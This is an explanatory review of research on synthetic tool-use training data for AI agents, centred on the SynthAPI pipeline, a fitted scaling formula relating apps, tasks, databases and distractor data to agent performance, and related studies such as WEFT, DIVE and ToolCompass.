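The SynthAPI pipeline uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write applications in Python. For each app, Gemini lists what a user could do with it, designs a database, and writes the functions that read or change the data. The 64 apps cover eight subjects, including shopping, music, finance and messaging. Together they have 10,472 APIs, about 60 percent of which change data.

Each task has a short instruction, a starting database, a checking program and a reference solution in code. If the instruction is to buy a red mug, the database needs at least a red mug and the user's account. SynthAPI keeps a task only if the check fails on the starting database and passes after the reference solution runs. This removes many impossible tasks, but Gemini writes all four parts, so the check and the solution can contain the same mistake. Another model, GLM-5.2, then attempts the task up to four times,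 and its first success becomes the training record.

The researchers could set four quantities separately:

| Control | Symbol | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | A | How many applications, and therefore how many tools |
| Tasks per app | T | How many different instructions each app has |
| Databases per task | S | How many starting databases share one instruction |
| Distractor data | D | How many batches of data each database contains |

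The number of tasks is N = A × T × S. With S = 4, the model gets the request for a red mug four times, each time with different products, addresses and past orders. With D = 1, the database contains little beyond what the task needs. Each increase in D adds a batch of plausible but irrelevant records, such as similar products or old orders.

Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on different selections of them. They tested the models on AppWorld and on four new SynthAPI apps, then combined the results into one score. A score of 0 means a model did not improve on the starting model, and a score of 1 means it matched the best result of any trained model.

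### More apps or more tasks?

With a fixed total number of tasks, adding apps leaves fewer tasks per app. For the 9B model, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, while 64 apps were clearly best with 4,096 or more. The other model sizes showed the same trend.

Spreading 512 tasks across 64 apps leaves only eight tasks per app. Szot and colleagues suggest that practising with a few tools brings faster gains at first. But the models trained on eight apps levelled off at a much lower score. A lack of unused tools doesn't explain this, because even at 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks used only 51 percent of the tools in the median app.

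The researchers balanced the apps across the eight subjects, so a set of 8 apps had one for each subject and a set of 64 had eight for each. The improvement therefore came from having several apps on the same subject, such as shopping, rather than from covering new subjects. Including many similar services could keep a model from depending on how one particular service works.

Similarly, one database per instruction was best up to 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. Distractor data also mattered more in larger datasets, where D = 4 did much better than D = 1 or D = 2.

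The researchers repeated the comparison of apps and tasks using SimSAT's records. With up to 512 tasks, 32 apps generally did worse than 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 apps did better than 16. The crossover therefore happens with both SynthAPI and SimSAT, though possibly at different numbers of tasks.

### The scaling formula

Szot and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the score P from the four controls:

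P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is a ceiling on the score, which rises with the number of apps, the number of databases per task and the amount of distractor data. The second factor is the share of that ceiling the model reaches with T tasks per app. More tasks bring the share closer to 1 but can't raise the ceiling. Because of the logarithms, each doubling adds the same amount inside the brackets.

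The remaining letters are constants, fitted separately for each model size. For the 9B model, c₀ = −0.25, c₁ = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b₁ = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. With S = 1 and D = 2, these values reproduce the crossover:

| Total tasks | Apps | Tasks per app | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
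| 4,096 | 8 | 512 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

With eight apps, eight times as many tasks add only 0.05, because the model is already close to its ceiling.

To test the formula, the researchers set aside the quarter of training runs that used the most computation and fitted its constants to the rest. These runs used up to 16 times as much computation as any in the fit. The formula's predictions for them were off by an average of 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the number of tasks.

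This is good evidence that the composition of the data matters, but the simpler formula was easy to improve on because it must predict the same score for 8 apps as for 64. The better formula multiplies A, S and D together, so doubling any one of them has the same predicted effect, and the formula can't show which of the three is most useful.

### Two mixtures of 32,768 tasks

The researchers then compared two datasets of the same size:

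| | Task-heavy mixture | Varied mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 32 | 64 |
| Tasks per app | 1,024 | 128 |
| Databases per task | 1 | 4 |
| Distractor setting | 2 | 4 |
| Total tasks | 32,768 | 32,768 |

For the 9B model, the formula gives 0.75 for the task-heavy mixture and 0.83 for the varied one. The varied mixture raises the ceiling from 0.76 to 0.89, which outweighs a small loss from having fewer tasks per app.

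Each cell in the next table gives the success rates, in percent, of the 4B, 9B and 27B models, in that order. ASTRA-Bench tests assistants that work with a person's own data through six apps. The AppWorld figures are for its harder set of tasks.

| Test | Starting model | Task-heavy | Varied | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 14.7 / 26.4 / 61.5 | 38.4 / 53.0 / 73.8 | 45.0 / 56.2 / 74.1 | 66.4 / 77.0 / 81.5 |
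| BFCL, multi-turn | 27.3 / 39.3 / 54.4 | 44.9 / 47.5 / 59.6 | 48.8 / 49.9 / 61.5 | 51.1 / 53.6 / 65.0 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4 / 71.8 / 80.2 | 71.1 / 74.2 / 77.3 | 72.3 / 75.5 / 79.3 | 74.2 / 76.8 / 82.3 |
| New SynthAPI apps | 0.3 / 1.5 / 20.0 | 51.3 / 56.0 / 64.0 | 56.0 / 63.0 / 68.0 | 53.0 / 64.0 / 69.8 |

The varied mixture scored higher than the task-heavy one in all 12 comparisons, but usually by a small margin. On the three tests from outside the project, it led by an average of 2.5 points, while the task-heavy mixture improved on the starting models by an average of 11.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on SynthAPI's tasks, whichever the mixture. On AppWorld's ordinary set, however, the 4B model fell from 47.5 to 39.3 percent with the task-heavy mixture and stayed about level with the varied one, at 47.0 percent.

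The comparison also can't separate the effects of the individual controls, because the varied mixture doubles the number of apps, quadruples the number of databases and doubles the distractor setting all at once. If the distractor setting had stayed at 2, the formula would predict 0.81 for the 9B model instead of 0.83, so distractor data accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain the formula predicts.

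More data still helped once the data were varied. The full collection has 14 times as many tasks as either mixture and no more apps than the varied one, yet training on it raised the 9B model's AppWorld score from 56.2 to 77.0 percent. Part of that gain may come from longer training, because the models trained on the full collection for four passes instead of one.

### What the formula leaves out

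Szot and colleagues warn that they have validated the formula on only one pipeline. SynthAPI has no simulated user, so the formula has no term for the number of turns, although Toucan's conversations seemed to help with customer service. Every task stays within one app, so the study didn't vary combinations of tools either. SynthAPI also has no real APIs, so it leaves out services that disappear and misleading documentation written by outside developers. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning for every setting would have cost too much.

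The tests also don't show how well the models would handle an unfamiliar interface, because in training and in every test the agent wrote Python and found its tools through the same small set of functions, such as `list_tools`. With the task-heavy mixture, the 9B model improved from 1.5 to 56.0 percent on the new SynthAPI apps, much more than on the other tests, probably in part because it learned how SynthAPI's apps tend to work. These apps count towards the score that the formula predicts, and they use the highest distractor setting, which may favor models trained with that setting.

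### New subjects and real tools

Every SynthAPI selection covered all eight subjects, so the study doesn't show what new subjects add. Lee and colleagues tested this with SimSAT's records by training Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 3,524 trajectories drawn from three to twelve subject areas. The model's combined success rate on AppWorld and OfficeBench rose steadily from 62.5 percent with three areas to 67.7 percent with twelve. But the researchers added the areas in a fixed order, so the improvement may partly reflect which ones they added. Document authoring, for example, is close to the office work in OfficeBench.

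*DIVE* (2026) runs real tools first and then writes tasks from the results. With the holiday service, it would look up Japan's holidays, find Marine Day in the response, and then write a question whose answer is its date. This ensures that the task can be solved and that the answer is already known. In these experiments, increasing the diversity of the training data improved performance on unfamiliar tools more than increasing the quantity did, and reinforcement learning helped more when the data were diverse. According to Szot and colleagues, *DIVE* studies question answering based on evidence, so its findings may not apply to tasks that change data.

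### Why did older datasets lower scores on AppWorld?

Szot and colleagues also list AppWorld scores for models trained on ToolAlpaca and ToolACE. Seven of the eight are below the starting model, some by more than 20 points. But the researchers took the trained models' scores from Lee and colleagues and measured the starting models themselves, with a different setup. Lee and colleagues' own starting scores are mostly much lower:

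| Model and task set | Start, SynthAPI study | Start, SimSAT study | ToolAlpaca | ToolACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary | 47.5% | 27.8% | 25.7% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, harder | 14.7% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary | 45.4% | 25.2% | 24.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder | 26.4% | 15.4% | 15.7% | 12.4% |

The effect of ToolAlpaca is best judged by comparing the second and third columns of scores. In that comparison, the 4B model's apparent loss of 21.8 points on ordinary tasks shrinks to 2.1, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. ToolAlpaca made little difference to these two models, while ToolACE lowered their scores.

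Lee and colleagues tested seven Qwen models. On AppWorld's ordinary tasks, training on ToolAlpaca lowered the scores of five models, and ToolACE lowered the scores of three. On OfficeBench, each dataset lowered the scores of all seven. Qwen3.5-9B's score on OfficeBench's two-application tasks fell from 68.6 percent to 7.8 percent with ToolAlpaca and 36.3 percent with ToolACE.

Lee and colleagues suggest that these datasets focus too much on APIs that only read data. That may be part of the reason, but there are at least four others.

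GPT-3.5 wrote ToolAlpaca's solutions in 2023, and a 2026 model may get worse by imitating it. Lee and colleagues tested a weaker teacher by regenerating SimSAT's trajectories with GLM-4.7 instead of GLM-5.1. Qwen3.5-9B's score on AppWorld's harder tasks was 54.2 percent with the weaker teacher and 65.4 percent with the stronger one, but even the lower score was far above where it started. A stronger teacher therefore helps, but good results don't require the best one. GLM-4.7 is much newer than GPT-3.5, so the experiment can't show how much harm ToolAlpaca's teacher did.

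ToolAlpaca's records average fewer than two steps, while an AppWorld task takes about 45 calls. A model trained on short records could learn to stop too early. Nobody has tested this by lengthening ToolAlpaca's tasks and keeping everything else the same.

**Different formats.** ToolAlpaca did more harm on OfficeBench, which uses JSON as ToolAlpaca does, than on AppWorld, which requires Python. An unfamiliar format therefore can't be the whole problem. A similar but incompatible format may interfere more than a completely different one.

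ToolAlpaca may have helped Vicuna but not Qwen3.5-9B because the two models started with different abilities. Vicuna could barely use tools, while Qwen3.5-9B already solved most of OfficeBench's two-application tasks, so its score had further to fall. This doesn't explain why older data such as ToolAlpaca and ToolACE also failed to help weak models. Qwen3-1.7B solved none of AppWorld's ordinary tasks at the start, and it reached 13.9 percent with SimSAT but only 0.1 percent with ToolAlpaca and 0.2 percent with ToolACE.

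The training procedure may have added to the damage. Lee and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data by default, or five for Qwen3.5, while ToolAlpaca used three. More passes over short, similar records could make a model forget more of what it knew.

Results for newer datasets show that age isn't the main problem. Simia, a 2025 dataset, is based on OfficeBench's APIs. Training on it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on OfficeBench's two-application tasks from 22.8 to 40.4 percent, but cut Qwen3-14B's score on AppWorld's ordinary tasks from 33.2 to 6.5 percent. Inconsistent responses can also do harm. When SimSAT's simulator had no memory of earlier calls, its data lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on OfficeBench's two-application tasks.

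### Practice with different interfaces

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, studied the effect of format more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 simple tasks about places and calculations, then tested it with one detail changed at a time. In some tests, they renamed the field `arguments` to `args`, replaced a tool's name with a random identifier such as `Tool_2A3D`, or returned a table instead of JSON. In others, they kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid its use.

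Fine-tuned models and those trained with reinforcement learning both scored almost perfectly on the unaltered tests and lost accuracy on the altered ones. The fine-tuned models relied heavily on memorised names and sequences of calls. The models trained with reinforcement learning made more use of the descriptions but tended to miss that a task was impossible. The tests used invented tools in a narrow range of subjects, so the losses may be larger or smaller in other settings. Still, the results make it plausible that a model trained on a dataset with one fixed format learns the format along with the skill.

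Varying the format of training data may help a model use unfamiliar tools even when the tasks stay the same. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11,884 tasks that use generated MCP servers. It presented each task in two ways, either as a complete brief or through a simulated user who made one request after another. It also ran the tasks in three agent programs: ReAct, OpenClaw and Hermes. Each program has its own prompts, memory, tool-call format and error recovery.

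The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on different combinations of the resulting trajectories and tested it on three sets of agent tasks:

| Training data | Toolathlon-Verified | AutomationBench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete brief, ReAct | 27.78% | 10.50% | 59.55% |
| Simulated user, ReAct | 19.44% | 4.67% | 57.51% |
| Both, ReAct | 32.41% | 13.67% | 61.29% |
| Both, with OpenClaw added | 39.51% | 22.00% | 63.58% |
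| Both, with OpenClaw and Hermes added | 45.99% | 26.50% | 64.00% |

Training on both the complete brief and the simulated user gave an average of 3.18 points more than training on the complete brief alone, even though the simulated user was the weaker choice alone. Adding the two other programs gave a further 9.71 points. The tests ran in their own programs, so the model had to adapt to another interface each time.

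Mao and colleagues kept the tasks the same but don't say whether they also kept the number of trajectories the same. Running each task in three programs instead of one could easily produce more training data, and some of the 9.71 points may come from that. Still, varying the interfaces seems to be an easy way to get more from a limited set of tasks, though it didn't make up for the rest of the developer's own training. Qwen's released version of the same model scored higher than the WEFT version on Claw-Eval, BFCL and τ²-bench, according to the developer's figures, which Mao and colleagues cite.

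### Tools with similar functions

An unfamiliar tool often has a familiar function. For example, searching for a product on Amazon is much like searching for a song on Spotify, so practice with one should help a model with the other. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolCompass* that ordinary reinforcement learning made poor use of this similarity. They examined a trained Qwen3.5-9B model's numerical representations of its tool calls on AppWorld. Calls to the same app were close together even when they did different things, while calls with the same function in different apps were far apart.

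Their remedy adds a training objective but no tools or tasks. GPT-5.6-sol sorted AppWorld's APIs into 14 functions, such as searching a list, creating an object or sending a message. The added objective pulled together the representations of calls with the same function and pushed apart those with different functions.

None of the 90 training tasks used Amazon or Gmail, and all 417 tasks in the harder test set needed at least one of them. The table shows success on those tasks:

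| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.83% | 61.15% |
| With calls grouped by function | 64.75% | 70.02% |

Grouping by function also cut wasted calls from 12.75 to 4.07 per task. A language model classified the calls, counting one as wasted if the task didn't require it and it revealed nothing useful. Calls that weren't required but revealed something useful increased slightly. Training with MatchTIR, an earlier method that rewards a model for matching recorded calls, led to the fewest calls but reduced the 4B model's success rate to 53.96 percent. A model that sticks closely to known solutions may not explore enough to learn how a new tool works.

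Lv and colleagues proposed adding noise to tool names and responses during fine-tuning. When Fang and colleagues adapted this idea to reinforcement learning, the 4B model scored 51.56 percent on the Amazon and Gmail tasks, lower than with ordinary training. Variation that helps a model use renamed tools may therefore do little to help it use new apps, although Lv and colleagues designed the method for fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

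Amazon and Gmail were new to the models, but they belong to the same simulated world as the training apps. Fang and colleagues set a harder test with FTRL, another collection of tool-use tasks, by leaving three of its nine functions out of training: calculating or measuring, analysing or summarising, and identifying or classifying. On tasks that needed at least one of these, grouping by function raised a combined measure of precision and completeness from 56.70 to 60.42. The benefit was smaller than for new apps with familiar functions, which suggests that a dataset should cover each important function in several apps. The researchers didn't test this directly, because they changed the training objective and not the data.
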